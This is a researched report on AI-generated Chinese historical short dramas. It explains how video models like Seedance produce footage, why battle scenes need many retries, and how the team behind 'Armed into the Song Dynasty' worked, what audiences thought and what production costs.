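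Neither study measured whether a model can tell one dynasty from another. *Seedream 2.0* (2025), ByteDance's report on its image model, acknowledges that the Tang, Song, Yuan, Ming and Qing each have distinct features. Professional designers graded the model's pictures for 350 prompts on Chinese dress, food, architecture and customs, and it scored higher than its competitors. However, this was ByteDance's own test, and a picture can look convincingly Chinese while mixing features from several dynasties.

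In smaller studies, older models sometimes got even the country wrong. A participant in *I Recall the Past* (2025) asked for a Chinese temple street and got something she compared to a Chinatown. In *Hanfu-Bench* (2025), models redesigned traditional Han Chinese dress for modern wear, and an evaluator noticed that some of the figures resembled Japanese manga characters.

### What a design can be checked against

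A text prompt costs nothing, but it prevents only the errors that someone has anticipated. Software can help correct the obvious ones. *Gen-Diaolou* (2026) describes a system for picturing the fortified towers of Kaiping, in southern China, as they were in the 1930s. If a user asks for a glass curtain wall, the system substitutes masonry and iron window grilles. In *When Cultures Move*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divided video prompts, some of them about Chinese culture, into person, action and place, and gave each part to a specialised AI agent, which made the videos more culturally relevant. Even so, a prompt for a "Song official's hat" still produces whatever the model has learned to associate with those words.

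Surviving paintings show how hats, collars, sleeves and posture went together, so they are the best protection against mixing styles from different dynasties. The designer also needs to know when the artist worked. *The Night Revels of Han Xizai* depicts a tenth-century party, but scholars generally regard the surviving scroll as a later Song copy, and the furniture it shows may date from the copyist's time.

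Excavated objects are better evidence of material, size and construction. Designers can use them to avoid giving a belt an impossible buckle or a robe a modern cut. Their colours are less reliable, because dyes fade and change in the ground, and people may have chosen burial clothes that they would not have worn at court.

A historical adviser can tell the team which of these sources applies. An adviser also knows things that a single picture or object may not show, such as who stood where and who bowed first. Han and colleagues found video models weaker at ritual, so the adviser needs to see the finished clips as well as the reference images.

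The maker of *Yanbian Qingmei* put some of her questions about the Tang to an AI system instead. Such a system can recognise an object in a picture and still miss that it doesn't belong there. *AnachroBench* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 1,600 photographs taken between 1870 and 1929 in eight countries, including China, with modern objects such as drones and golf carts inserted. It asked each model whether the object was there and, separately, whether the scene fitted its time and place. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had spotted the object, it rejected the scene 92% of the time, slightly more often than human evaluators did. GPT-4o did so 74% of the time, and most of the open-source models less than half the time. Newer models may do better, but a drone in an old photograph is much easier to recognise as out of place than a Ming hat in a Song court.

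Park and colleagues had six models explain their answers in a set of difficult cases. The models mentioned the object in 165 of 175 correct answers but only 28 of 329 wrong ones. This suggests that a maker would do better to ask a model what each man has on his head, and compare the answer with a list, than to ask whether the whole scene looks right.

### A worked check: the Song court in 1126

Suppose the script calls for an ordinary court audience at the Northern Song palace in Kaifeng in 1126, the year before the dynasty lost its capital. The occasion affects the costumes, because officials wore different robes and tall crowns for great ceremonies.

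Three sources cover much of what the designer needs. The official *History of Song* records the dress rules, including a 1078 change that abolished blue robes for the lowest ranks. *Yingzao fashi*, a government building manual printed in 1103, gives the proportions of timber frames and bracket sets, the interlocking blocks and arms under the eaves. *Auspicious Cranes*, a painting from 1112 attributed to Emperor Huizong, shows the roof of the palace's main gate.

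| Check | What fits 1126 | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Official colours | Purple for ranks one to four, scarlet for five and six, green for seven to nine | Blue robes, correct before 1078 |
| Tablets held by officials | Ivory with purple or scarlet, wood with green | The same tablet for everyone |
| Headgear | Black cap with long, straight, level wings, for emperor and officials alike | Drooping Tang tails or the shorter, rounded wings of the Ming |
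| Front of the robe | No rank badge | A square badge with a bird or animal, introduced in 1391 |
| Furniture | A raised seat for the emperor, with officials standing | Officials kneeling on mats throughout, or late Ming hardwood chairs |
| Roof | A hipped roof (sloping on all four sides) with large ornaments at the ends of the ridge | A copy of the Forbidden City |
| Brackets | Large sets that help carry deep eaves | Small, closely packed Ming or Qing sets |
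| Name board | Correct traditional characters | Simplified or invented characters |

This list does not settle every question. The emperor could grant a man a colour above his rank, so a purple robe on a junior official may be right if the script explains it. The painting shows a gate but not the throne hall, so the designer has to infer the hall from the painting, the manual and the few Northern Song temple halls that still stand.

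Fine details such as the thin wings of the caps and the repeated brackets can change during generation. A cap that was correct in the asset library may have Ming wings after the minister turns his head, so somebody should pause each finished clip at the beginning, middle and end and check it against the list again.

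## Generating battles and crowds

A video model generates the whole frame at once, so an attempt at a shot of an army costs the same as an attempt at a shot of one man. Crowd shots fail more often, however. The makers of one hit war drama keep about one in three generations of an ordinary shot, but sometimes only one in twenty of a battle shot.

### How a model turns a prompt into a clip

ByteDance has published the most detail about its oldest version. *Seedance 1.0* (2025), its technical report on the model it launched in June 2025, describes a process with five main steps:

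1. A language model rewrites the user's prompt as a long caption, in the style of the captions that ByteDance attached to its training videos. A request for a cavalry charge at dusk becomes a paragraph about the riders, the light and the camera.
2. A text encoder turns the caption into tokens.
3. The system fills a three-dimensional grid with random noise. Each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames and holds 48 numbers. The same block of ordinary video has 3,072 numbers, so the grid is 64 times smaller than the video it represents.
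4. A transformer removes the noise in steps. Its spatial layers compare the cells within a frame with one another and with the caption, so that the picture makes sense and matches the request. Its temporal layers compare cells across frames, so that a movement continues from one moment to the next.
5. A decoder expands the cleaned grid into 480p video, and a second model, the refiner, enlarges this to 720p or 1080p and adds detail.

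Developers train models of this type by adding noise to real clips and teaching the models to remove it. If a filmmaker supplies an opening image, the model receives it without noise, along with a mask that marks which frames to follow.

Each attempt normally starts from different noise, so the same prompt and pictures give a different battle every time, which is why "drawing cards" can work.

Less is public about the later versions. Global Times noted that Seedance 1.0's clips were silent and that makers needed separate software for voices and lip movements. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes a model that generates sound and picture together. *Seedance 2.0* describes a "unified" architecture that accepts text, images, video and sound, but gives neither the compression figures nor the design of the layers. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), which announced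 Seedance 2.5 on 31 July, says the new version builds on the same architecture. Seedance 2.5 doubles the maximum clip length to 30 seconds and accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references. The newer models probably work much like 1.0, but their grids may be finer or coarser.

### Why a thousand horsemen cost no more than one

The number of cells depends on the length and resolution of the clip. In Seedance 1.0, a vertical frame of 480 by 864 pixels is divided into a grid of 30 by 54, or 1,620 cells. A five-second clip at 24 frames a second has about 50,000 cells. The model does the same amount of calculation whether the clip shows one man or a thousand.

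Adding people to a shot probably doesn't raise the cost of generating it. ByteDance does not discuss the cost of crowds, so this is an inference from Seedance's design, but prices are consistent with it. Resellers quoted in 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价* charged by the second, with a higher rate for higher resolution.

The same grid leaves few cells for each rider in a large crowd. The face of a soldier who stands nearly as tall as the frame covers about 30 cells, but when a thousand horsemen fill the frame, each has fewer than two cells for his face, weapon and horse combined, even with no sky or ground in the picture. When the picture is enlarged, the refiner has to add most of the detail a viewer sees.

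### What goes wrong in a crowd

Conventional effects software can store a skeleton, a weapon and a position for every digital soldier. A video model works from cells, with no separate record of each soldier. Where two spearmen overlap, the same cells describe parts of both, and when the men separate they may have three arms between them or a spear growing out of a shoulder. Even shots of single characters often show hands passing through objects and limbs changing shape, according to a November article in World Journal.

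Collisions fail for a related reason. The model has learned what a collision usually looks like, but it does not calculate weight or force. A horse can run through another horse, and a rider can fall before the lance reaches him. In *AI-generated dramas gain traction as technology improves, but questions remain*, Cheng reported that Zheng Zhong, who works on the rival model Vidu, said models still need a better understanding of objects' weight and the mechanics of movement. Cheng also wrote that choppy action had begun to improve with models released since January 2026.

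Horses are hard to generate even without a collision. A galloping horse completes a stride in a little under half a second, or about ten frames. Seedance 1.0 packs four frames into each time step of its grid, so a stride has to fit into two or three steps. The legs are thin, they cross one another, and they have to land in the right order. When the model confuses a near leg with a far one, the horse seems to slide over the ground.

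Other faults appear only when an editor puts two clips side by side. A reference image of a general fixes his face and armour, but not his army's position. Film crews normally keep the camera on one side of an imaginary line between two armies, so that each army faces the same way on screen. If the model puts the camera on the other side in the next clip, the Song cavalry appear to turn round and charge their own men. Two armies in similar armour can also swap colours or banners between clips.

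### How the models score

ByteDance tested Seedance 2.0 and four models from other companies (Kling 2.6, Kling 3.0, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6) on many kinds of movement. The scores show how much harder groups are than pairs. The table gives average motion scores out of 5 for clips that start from a still picture, a method often used by teams with approved designs.

| Type of shot | Seedance 2.0 | Best rival |
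|---|---|---|
| Interaction between subjects of the same type | 3.64 | 2.91 |
| Combat with visual effects | 3.63 | 2.63 |
| Interaction between different types, such as a person and an animal | 3.50 | 3.38 |
| Group motion | 3.00 | 2.63 |
| Everyday physical reactions | 2.87 | 2.73 |
| Advanced camera movement | 2.71 | 2.71 |

The model can therefore easily generate a duel or a single rider. A battle shot combines its three weakest categories: many people moving at once, physical contact, and usually a sweeping camera. *Seedance 2.0* calls group motion "hard for everyone".

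ByteDance was testing its own product, so these numbers need some caution. The group scores are multiples of one-eighth, which suggests they rest on only about eight clips per model. The overall ranking has outside support from Arena, a public site where users choose between two anonymous clips. In April 2026 Seedance 2.0 led the text-to-video table by 79 points, which means users would prefer it to the runner-up about 61% of the time. But Arena doesn't separate out votes on crowd scenes, and ByteDance's categories include neither armies nor horses' gaits.

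ByteDance also tested whether a model could continue an existing video, the closest of its tests to maintaining continuity in a battle. Seedance 2.0 scored 2.88 out of 3 for following instructions about what should happen next. Its remaining faults included colour shifts and missing or duplicated subjects, and the latter two could change the size of an army between shots. It did worse at extending a clip seamlessly. Only 32% of its extensions earned full marks for following the task, compared with 89% for Google's Veo 3.1, although Veo could extend only videos it had generated itself. Independent tests of earlier systems, described in the previous section, found that even individual characters drifted from the second shot onward.

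Seedance 2.5 may do better on all these measures, but ByteDance gave no comparable scores in its announcement. The company acknowledged that complex motion and scenes with several interacting subjects still need work.

### The arithmetic of retries

If a share *p* of generations is usable, a shot takes 1/*p* attempts on average. There is always a first attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and the maker has to start again. The average number of attempts *N* is therefore 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, so *N* = 1/*p*. An average of three attempts per shot means a usable rate of 33%, and an average of 20 means 5%.

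The makers of *Armed into the Song Dynasty* have given similar figures. City News Service's *Grassroots AI Crew Turns Song Dynasty Saga into a Short-drama Juggernaut* reported that their ordinary shots might take three generations, while battles often took 10 or more and sometimes over 20. UDN attributed much the same numbers to Li Chaohua, the chief producer. World Journal reported three or four attempts for most shots and said more than 20 was normal for a large battle. All three articles describe the same team, so they are not independent evidence.

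If an ordinary shot takes three attempts and a battle shot takes 20, a drama averages 3 + 17*b* attempts per shot, where *b* is the share of its shots that show battles.

| Battles as a share of shots | Average attempts if a battle shot takes 10 | Average attempts if it takes 20 | Share of all generations spent on battles, at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0% |
| 10% | 3.7 | 4.7 | 43% |
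| 30% | 5.1 | 8.1 | 74% |
| 50% | 6.5 | 11.5 | 87% |

A writer who raises the share of battle shots from 10% to 30% therefore increases the number of generations needed by about 70%. Even at 10%, battle shots account for more than 40% of all generations.

The number of attempts also varies widely around the average of 20. Half of all battle shots would succeed within 14 attempts, but 36% would still be unfinished after 20 and about 5% after 60. A team with a weekly deadline has to allow for shots that keep failing, or have another way to tell that part of the story.

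A small chance of error per soldier can produce success rates as low as 5%. Suppose a viewer could notice faults in 20 soldiers, and the model gets each one right 86% of the time. All 20 will be right in only 5% of generations. With 100 soldiers, the model would need to get each one right 97% of the time to reach the same rate. These figures are only illustrative, because real faults tend to cluster.

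The 1/*p* rule is only approximate, because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the maker learns nothing from failures. Attempts at one shot use the same prompt, references and model, so if the model cannot produce what the prompt describes, the fortieth attempt is no more likely to work than the first. Suppose that half of a drama's battle shots have a usable rate of 50% and the other half 2%. Applying the rule to the average rate of 26% gives about four attempts per shot, but the actual average is 26 attempts, because the easier shots need two each and the difficult ones need 50.

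A sensible maker changes the prompt between attempts instead of running the same one 50 times. She rewords it, moves the camera back or removes a few horses, which improves the chance of a usable clip, or she gives up. An AI video director told 钛媒体 that Seedance was once so expensive that he would settle for a disappointing clip instead of paying for another attempt. A shot abandoned after six attempts is recorded in the statistics as one that took six. The number of attempts therefore depends on a team's standards as well as its model. Li told Global Times that the real difference between teams is their willingness to revise a shot repeatedly.

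### Why reported usable rates disagree

Reported usable rates for AI drama range from about 10% to over 90%, mostly because speakers defined "usable" differently.

The highest reported success rates are for ordinary footage or rely on a low standard of success. In April 2026, unnamed industry participants said in a Xinhua article republished by the World Internet Conference that better models had pushed the usable rate above 90%. They did not define "usable", and the article applied the figure to generated footage in general. A producer at DramaBox, a short-drama platform, put the odds of success at 95% in 聯合新聞網's *半年產22萬部，成功率僅1.3％！AI短劇全球狂潮讓3能力變稀缺* (2026). She was comparing AI with difficult actors, and meant that when the producer and writer agree, the generated performer has the right look, action and expression. According to the same article, the failure rate and the number of manual corrections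 determine the real cost.

A model can have a usability rate above 90% and a maker may still need three tries to get a good clip, because the rate depends on the pass mark. In ByteDance's tests, 97.6% of the clips Seedance 2.0 made from text alone scored at least 3 out of 5 for motion, which ByteDance calls the usability rate. 67% scored at least 4, and 10% scored 5. A maker also needs the clip to follow the prompt and look good, and 51% and 62% of clips, respectively, scored at least 4 on those measures. At most 51% can therefore have scored at least 4 on all three, and the share would be about 21% if the three scores were unrelated. A maker with that standard would need about two to five attempts, close to what the *Armed into the Song Dynasty* team reports for ordinary shots.

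The lowest figures for single shots come from World Journal, which reported in November that makers throw away 70% to 80% of their footage and that experienced teams keep only one shot in eight or ten. These figures conflict, because throwing away 70% to 80% means keeping about one shot in three to five. The lower rate may refer to shots with a lot of physical action, which the article was discussing at that point, but it does not say so.

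Huang Qiang, a vice president of the Chinese technology company Kunlun Tech, told Global Times that even with the best video models, his company's success rate in turning a batch of 100 clips into one good drama had never exceeded 20%. That rate is for whole dramas, and the rate for single clips could still be very high. If each of 100 clips had a 98.4% chance of fitting with the rest, the whole set would succeed only 20% of the time. Huang blamed the company's workflow, not the models, and a drama can also fail because the story is dull.

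The best planning figure for a battle is 10 to 20 attempts. It comes from one team, but none of the higher rates was for battles.

### Making a battle easier to generate

Shortening the shots saves the most. Suppose that a ten-second battle shot has a usable rate of 5% and that faults are equally likely at any moment. A five-second shot would then have a usable rate of 22%, the square root of 5%, and take about 4.5 attempts. Two of them would need 45 seconds of generated video, compared with 200 seconds for the single long shot. The saving is smaller in practice because some faults are present from the first frame. Seedance 2.0 also generates at least four seconds at a time, so a two-second shot still requires generating four. With each extra cut, the armies may also swap sides between shots. The 30-second clips of Seedance 2.5 need fewer joins but leave more time for something to go wrong.

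A storyboard can prevent some of the errors at the joins. For a battle, the maker needs to add a map of the field to the software's list of shots and state in every prompt which army is on the left. Seedance 2.5 also accepts a "clay render", a rough animation with plain grey figures that sets the positions, paths and camera. This makes up for the lack of a list of soldiers more directly than a written prompt could, but somebody has to know how to build and animate the figures. ByteDance Seed demonstrated clay renders with a fantasy flight and the assembly of a car. Its example of a large group was a concert, where the orchestra, choir and audience mostly stay in their places.

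The *Armed into the Song Dynasty* team tries to assign a large battle to one person so that neighbouring scenes do not look noticeably different, World Journal reported. This needs no extra compute, but the slowest work in the drama then depends on one person. A battle of 30 shots at 20 attempts each produces 600 generations, and watching them all once takes 100 minutes if each lasts ten seconds. The team also adds bit-part soldiers to its asset library to stop the model from swapping their faces.

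Some teams test the action on their own computers at about 420p, then use software to enlarge the clip they choose. World Journal reported that this cuts the cost of trial and error from over 20 yuan per usable shot to less than one. Enlarging cannot recover facial detail that the small version lacks, so the method works better for distant cavalry than for a general's face. Generating clips locally can also be slow. 钛媒体 described a company that spent 150,000 yuan on running MiniMax's open model H3 itself, sometimes waited nearly two hours for a finished clip, and decided to keep buying Seedance. Other teams save money by using the best model only for the hardest shots, but they then have to match the look of footage from two models.

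Filmmakers can also hide details that are hard to generate by adding dust or smoke, or by showing soldiers from a distance or from behind. *Huo Qubing*, which was finished before Seedance 2.0 came out, appeared to do this. 自由娛樂's *導演說話了！「1神劇」創5億播放量 成本1.4萬、2天拍出史詩級大片* said that people who know the technology could still see flaws in the faces and backgrounds, and signs that the film had avoided what was hard to generate. The film still drew hundreds of millions of views, so most viewers probably did not mind.

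When a clip is nearly right, repairing it may be cheaper than generating a new one. Seedance 2.5 lets a user change an action or a character within a chosen stretch of time. ByteDance has published scores only for the editing tools in version 2.0, which averaged 2.20 out of 3 for carrying out the requested change. All the models it tested sometimes failed to make the change or altered something else, so a repair can fail too. Ordinary cutting is more dependable. An editor can keep the two good seconds of a charge, then cut to a drummer, a falling banner or the commander's face instead of showing the collision. This costs almost nothing, but if she does it too often, the battle becomes a series of close-ups and no longer shows the massed army, which was the reason for generating it.

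## A worked example: Armed into the Song Dynasty

Six people in different provinces made about 1,000 episodes of *Armed into the Song Dynasty* in eleven weeks. They had little more than a week to design, generate and edit each season, and they have described their work in more detail than most makers of AI drama.

### The story and the novel

The drama opens in 1122, five years before the fall of the Northern Song. According to Ren Huilan's review for Caixin, five modern soldiers fall through a time tunnel during a mission and land, fully armed, in Qinghe, a village at the foot of the Long mountains. Global Times listed them as a commander, a sniper, a weapons specialist, a communications expert and a medic. They train the villagers to resist cavalry raids from Western Xia, a neighbouring state, and later try to prevent the dynasty's fall. 江苏新闻's *超120亿播放量 AI短剧持械入宋为啥不烧心？* (2026) pointed out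 that they have no magic powers and that even household registers and travel permits cause them trouble.

In Sina Entertainment's *为什么“北宋”让人意难平？一部AI短剧给出的回答* (2026), a history blogger who writes as Chi Shi chose an early battle as the scene to show a newcomer. Western Xia scouts enter the village, and Lin Zhao, the lead character, organises a street fight. The sniper shoots the archers on the roofs, three groups close in, and the medic takes in the wounded behind them. Chi Shi was more impressed by the aftermath, when the survivors hold a funeral for the dead instead of celebrating.

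Cha Gen'er, the English teacher who wrote the novel, had never written about history before. Zhang Hansheng, who leads the production team, chose the book. The makers told Global Times they liked its group of characters who help one another, because they did not want a single hero who easily overcomes every obstacle.

### Six, ten or thirty makers

Zhang is 54 and comes from Shijiazhuang, in Hebei province. After several failed businesses he went home to care for his father, who had had a stroke, and looked for work he could do there. He began teaching himself to make AI video in March 2025. His first short film took five days, and by the next day it had more than 20 million plays on Douyin, World Journal reported. While making his second, he got up in the middle of the night because some platforms were cheaper and had shorter queues then.

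Other beginners joined him, and they named the team Old Eleven Theatre after his trainee number. Zhang's own business is a "one-person company" based in a start-up community for such firms in a Shijiazhuang mining district, according to 纵览新闻's *爆款短剧持械入宋是怎么制造出来的* (2026).

Reports give the size of the team as six, about ten or more than 30. According to 聯合新聞網's *紅果超夯AI劇豪奪66億次播放 54歲大叔自學AI帶隊製作*, Old Eleven Theatre has more than 30 members, six of whom form the core group for this series. The whole team works in five groups, each on a different drama.

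City News Service's "core crew of about 10" was probably the group of six described in HK01's *54歲欠債大叔自學AI短劇 《持械入宋》破66億次播放 賺千萬翻身*, perhaps with a few helpers. City News Service placed the crew's members in Guangdong, Anhui, Hubei, Jiangxi and Fujian, with Zhang in Shijiazhuang, Hebei. HK01 listed the same six provinces.

### From shared reading to a finished season

The team spent about two weeks preparing, according to UDN. Each member first read the novel alone. They then discussed how the characters, places and props should look, and put the approved designs in a shared asset library. They also revised the script and made sample footage. Li Chaohua, the chief producer and screenwriter, told Global Times that the team worked out the historical setting and the relationships between characters before it began generating video.

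The team based its designs for the five soldiers on the novel's descriptions, adjusted to suit the plot and its own taste. Zhang wanted viewers to recognise every character without a name caption. He complained that in some AI dramas the hair and clothes vary but the faces are identical. The team also looked up the robe colours for each Song rank and sought historical evidence for accessories and shoes.

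Next, an AI system turns the novel's chapters into a formatted script, and the makers divide the chapters among themselves. They add their own dialogue and write prompts for the lighting, colour and camera movement. 纵览新闻 described one person completing a chapter alone, but UDN listed script, shot prompts, generation, editing and production management as separate jobs. Both accounts could be right if one maker takes a chapter through most of these stages while Zhang and Li oversee the whole production, though some members may also specialise in editing.

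Dividing the work by chapter saves time because nobody has to wait for a colleague to finish an earlier stage. But it also means that several people make their own decisions about lighting and dialogue. An asset library can keep a general's face and armour the same, but his way of talking may change when another maker takes over.

A season of 100 episodes runs for 120 to 130 minutes, according to World Journal, though am730's *持械入宋｜54歲漢轉行自學製AI短劇 爆紅翻身還債* (2026) reported that the first ran for 154 minutes. If six people share 125 minutes equally, each has to finish about 21 minutes of drama a week, or three minutes a day, seven days a week.

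A season would need about 500 clips even if every one ran to Seedance 2.0's maximum of 15 seconds. At three or four attempts each, that means 1,500 to 2,000 generations, or roughly 250 to 330 for each maker. The real total is probably much higher, because battles take more attempts and most shots in an action drama last far less than 15 seconds.

The team released about one season every eight days, close to its target of one a week. Most reports date the launch to 22 August (Caixin says 21 August), and ten seasons were out by 7 November. Eleven seasons, with about 1,100 episodes, were out by 18 November, according to a commentary by Tang Yonghua in People's Daily.

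### More than 200 designs for Li Qingzhao

The Song poet Li Qingzhao, whom the drama calls Li Qingtang, was the hardest character to design. World Journal reported that Zhang said the team made more than 200 designs without getting what it wanted. The chief director then suggested starting from a surviving Song painting of ladies, and the team used AI to reproduce its look.

The finished character wears her hair in a high bun with a gold pin at one side, pearl earrings and plain make-up. The team gave her a slightly careworn face instead of the smooth skin and pointed chin common in AI dramas. This suits the 1122 setting, when the real poet was about 38.

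HK01 instead reported that the team had followed a well-known picture of Li Qingzhao herself. No authenticated portrait from her lifetime survives, and the familiar pictures date from centuries later. If the team used one of those, it may have copied a later artist's idea of Song dress. A Song painting of other women is much better evidence of how a woman of her period did her hair, though it cannot show what Li Qingzhao looked like.

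Neither account explains why the painting worked after so many failures. Like any reference image, it probably helped by giving the model a specific face, hairstyle and posture to follow instead of adjectives such as "learned".

Viewers also liked how she behaves. She holds firm opinions and does not need Wang Haochuan, one of the soldiers, to rescue her. At a banquet for the Qixi festival, the two argue about *ci*, lyrics written to fit existing tunes, moving from the poet Chen Shidao to the dispute over Su Shi, whose critics complained that he wrote *ci* like ordinary verse. Some viewers found Wang embarrassing. After a few drinks he recites "Man Jiang Hong", a patriotic poem attributed to the general Yue Fei, and has to pretend that a commander in the north-west wrote it.

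### Changing the video model

According to Tang, the team switched from Seedance 2.0 to Seedance 2.5 starting with the ninth and tenth seasons. He noticed more realistic light and texture, better large battles and more control over the expressions of minor characters. ByteDance had announced the new model three weeks before the drama began, but the team made most of the series with the older one. It may have wanted to avoid a visible change of style, or it may have had no time to learn a new tool between weekly deadlines. The asset library would have made the switch easier, because the team could give its approved pictures to either model.

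The audience grew at about the same time. Tiền Phong's *Nhóm tài xế, shipper U60 làm phim 12 tỷ view chấn động* reported that the early seasons drew only 600,000 to 700,000 views, which Zhang took for another failure, and that the drama became a sensation around the eighth and ninth seasons. Better pictures may have helped, but interest seems to have started rising before the change of model, and Tang gave much of the credit to the plot, especially Li Qingzhao's arrival and a great victory by Yue Fei.

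### 1.2, 4 or 12 billion views

Published totals for the drama differ by a factor of ten.

| Date given for the count | Total views | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | Over 4 billion | City News Service |
| First week of November | Over 6.6 billion | 聯合新聞網 |
| 6 November | Over 1.2 billion | Global Times |
| 6 November | Over 12 billion | am730 |
| 7 November | Over 12 billion | Lianhe Zaobao, Caixin |
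| 21 November (date of report) | Over 12 billion | 江苏新闻 |

The 1.2 billion figure is almost certainly a translation error. Chinese writers count large numbers in *yi*, units of 100 million, and the Chinese reports give 120 *yi*, which is 12 billion. Am730 gave 120 *yi* for the same day as Global Times, and other outlets had already reported several billion views.

World Journal treated 4, 6.6 and 12 billion views as successive totals for the first ten seasons. That order is plausible, but the dates leave too little time for the rise from 6.6 to 12 billion. The 聯合新聞網 article that gave the 6.6 billion figure also covered an event on 5 November, and am730's 12 billion was for 6 November. To add 5.4 billion views in a day, all of Hongguo's 168 million daily users would have had to watch about 32 episodes each. The 6.6 billion figure was probably already out of date, or the two counts covered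 different platforms.

The date of the 4 billion figure is doubtful too. Only six or seven seasons had come out by early October, before the surge that Tiền Phong described. City News Service also gave 11.41 million favourites on Hongguo, the same total 聯合新聞網 (UDN) reported in November, so it may have combined figures from different dates. UDN was still using the 4 billion figure in mid-November.

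The best figure is therefore 12 billion views across all platforms by 7 November, which Lianhe Zaobao attributed to the makers. The reports do not state how long someone has to watch for a view to count. If one view means one play of one episode, each of the 1,000 episodes had 12 million plays on average. A person who watched all ten seasons would have added 1,000 views, so the number of viewers must be far below 12 billion.

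Two other Hongguo figures are easy to misread. World Journal's later count of 14.8 million favourites adds the seasons together, so a devoted fan may be counted ten times. The peak "heat" of 82.06 million for one season is the app's popularity score, not a count of people or plays.

### What critics disliked

An article in World Journal, drawing on the Chinese outlet Ziniu News, argued that calling the drama "well made" was too generous. The characters' faces are stiff and their voices vary little in emotion. The drama repeatedly mispronounces personal names and official titles, and in some scenes the layout of the setting and the characters' positions make no sense. The article acknowledged the scale of the battles but objected that audiences now praise an AI drama merely because its characters' faces don't become distorted.

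Speech systems can easily make these mispronunciations because many Chinese characters have more than one reading, and old titles often preserve a rare one. The second character in *puye*, a title for chief ministers, is normally read *she*. Someone who knows the title can hear the error at once, but a maker who has to finish three minutes of drama that day may not know the title.

Critics disagreed about the faces. Tang thought the characters no longer looked alike and their expressions were more mature, while Chi Shi found that their "AI faces" still broke the illusion. They may have been thinking of different seasons, since Tang discussed the new model and Chi Shi's favourite scenes were from the first season. Or both may be right, because a face can be distinctive and still move stiffly.

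The drama's length drew complaints of padding, which even the Jiangxi propaganda department mentioned in its favourable post. Chi Shi thought the excitement of winning began to crowd out the historical reasoning as the series went on, and noted disputes over its chronology and geography. Tang thought the characters were limited, since all five soldiers are resolute and quick to act and none has much of an inner life. He considered this normal for a micro-drama, which simplifies conflicts so that the audience can enjoy imagining a different history.

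### Why viewers kept watching

The soldiers run out of petrol and ammunition, and their weapons sometimes misfire, so the result of a battle is less certain. Chi Shi said this changes the question from whether they can win to what they will win with and how long they can last. In one storyline they design a crossbow that villagers can make in large numbers from Song materials. He thought solving such a problem could be as satisfying as a victory with rifles.

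The heroes face opposition from Song institutions, which they cannot defeat with weapons. Each victory makes the court suspicious and so creates a new problem for Lin Zhao. Chi Shi valued this conflict more than accurate costumes. He also thought a real group like this would have had very little chance, because the Northern Song was warier of armed men outside its own system than of foreign enemies.

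The story has several plot lines, which is unusual in a micro-drama. Tang noted that each of the five soldiers has their own personality and task, while they all continue to protect one another. This gives the writers more material for 1,000 episodes than a single hero would, but it did not prevent the complaints about padding.

The setting also helped. Chi Shi contrasted the Song with the late Tang, when warlords would have crushed a small unit, and the late Ming, which faced too many crises at once. The Northern Song was rich and had capable soldiers, so viewers can imagine that a few better decisions would have saved it. In Caixin, Ren attributed the success more broadly to an audience for historical drama that other producers had failed to serve. She did not think the production was especially good.

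None of these explanations is complete, because two other teams adapted the same novel. Both could use the limited ammunition, the suspicious court and the fall of the dynasty, but only Old Eleven Theatre's version became popular. World Journal described it as the one in a lifelike style. Its popularity may be due to that style, the distinct faces, the weekly releases or luck.

### Why ByteDance promoted the amateur makers

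On 5 November Li Liang, a ByteDance vice-president, wrote on Weibo that a "non-professional" team, including a stay-at-home mother, a ride-hailing driver and office workers, had made the drama. He called the drama a work of "mass creation". According to 聯合新聞網, he also said that AI was turning thousands of talented people in every trade into directors of hit dramas.

The company was under criticism at the time. Lianhe Zaobao reported that an article about the power of Hongguo and ByteDance over the Chinese internet was circulating widely. Some analysts thought Li was trying to show that AI drama could give ordinary people work, in answer to the complaint that ByteDance was taking all the money from short drama. The NRTA publicly announced its two-month clean-up of micro-dramas the next day, so this was also a useful time for the company to have a popular AI drama with a reputation for substance.

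ByteDance also had a commercial interest, because it owns the fiction platform, the app and the video model behind the drama. Anyone the story persuades to try making an AI drama could become a customer for the model and a supplier to the app, whether or not their drama succeeds.

The story is accurate about the members' backgrounds, but calling them "non-professional" leaves out their experience. Zhang had studied for more than ten hours a day, and Li Chaohua recalled nearly a year of work without income. am730 reported that the team had made almost 40 dramas by November. Zhang has been more cautious than ByteDance. In remarks carried by Tiền Phong, he warned that learning the tools does not guarantee a profit and said that several AI drama companies he knows are laying off staff or going bankrupt.

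## What it costs, what it earns and whose work it replaces

The makers of *Armed into the Song Dynasty* spend about 100,000 yuan on compute for each season, or roughly 800 yuan per finished minute. World Journal reported that they draw no wages, so this figure leaves out a week's work by six people. Most published costs for AI drama omit something, and how much cheaper it looks than filming depends on what the AI and filming figures each include.

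### Cost per finished minute

陳 reports that Xiong Binghui, founder of Kemeng AI, said ten people had made an AI drama of about 100 minutes in ten days for 100,000 to 150,000 yuan, while a filmed costume drama rarely cost less than 800,000. Xiong did not itemise the cost. For 100 days of work, wages of only 500 yuan a day would come to 50,000 yuan, half of the lower figure.

Production costs rose during the year. In spring, Huang Haonan, whose studio makes AI comic dramas, told Xinmin Weekly that production cost 1,000 to 1,200 yuan a minute. In August, the producer Chen Qi said the cost of AI short dramas had risen from 1,000 yuan a minute to 3,000 or even 5,000 in about half a year, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸AI短劇半年上線逾22萬部 1000部AI漫劇僅1部爆款* (2026).

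Filmed costume drama can also cost much less than 800,000 yuan. Huxiu's *从横店狂飙到好莱坞* (2026) described a 60-episode drama that Shangguan Yunhao, a Hengdian producer, helped to make in five days. It cost about 200,000 yuan and earned about 400,000. 温州网's *竖屏剧组暴跌82.5%，15万群演“投喂”AI* (2026) described a more expensive production, a household-intrigue drama that was finishing a seven-day shoot at Hengdian in late October and cost about 1.1 million yuan in total. The drama's producer, Li Kangsheng, said the same production would have cost 1.3 million a year earlier.

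| Production | What the figure covers | Yuan per finished minute |
|---|---|---|
| *Huo Qubing*, first version | Compute only | 400–750 |
| *Armed into the Song Dynasty* | Compute only | 770–830 |
| AI comic drama, spring 2026 | Production, not itemised | 1,000–1,200 |
| Kemeng AI's drama | "Cost", not itemised | 1,000–1,500 |
| AI short drama, August 2026 | Production, not itemised | 3,000–5,000 |
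| *Huo Qubing* team's price to clients | Compute, labour and profit | 6,000–18,000 |
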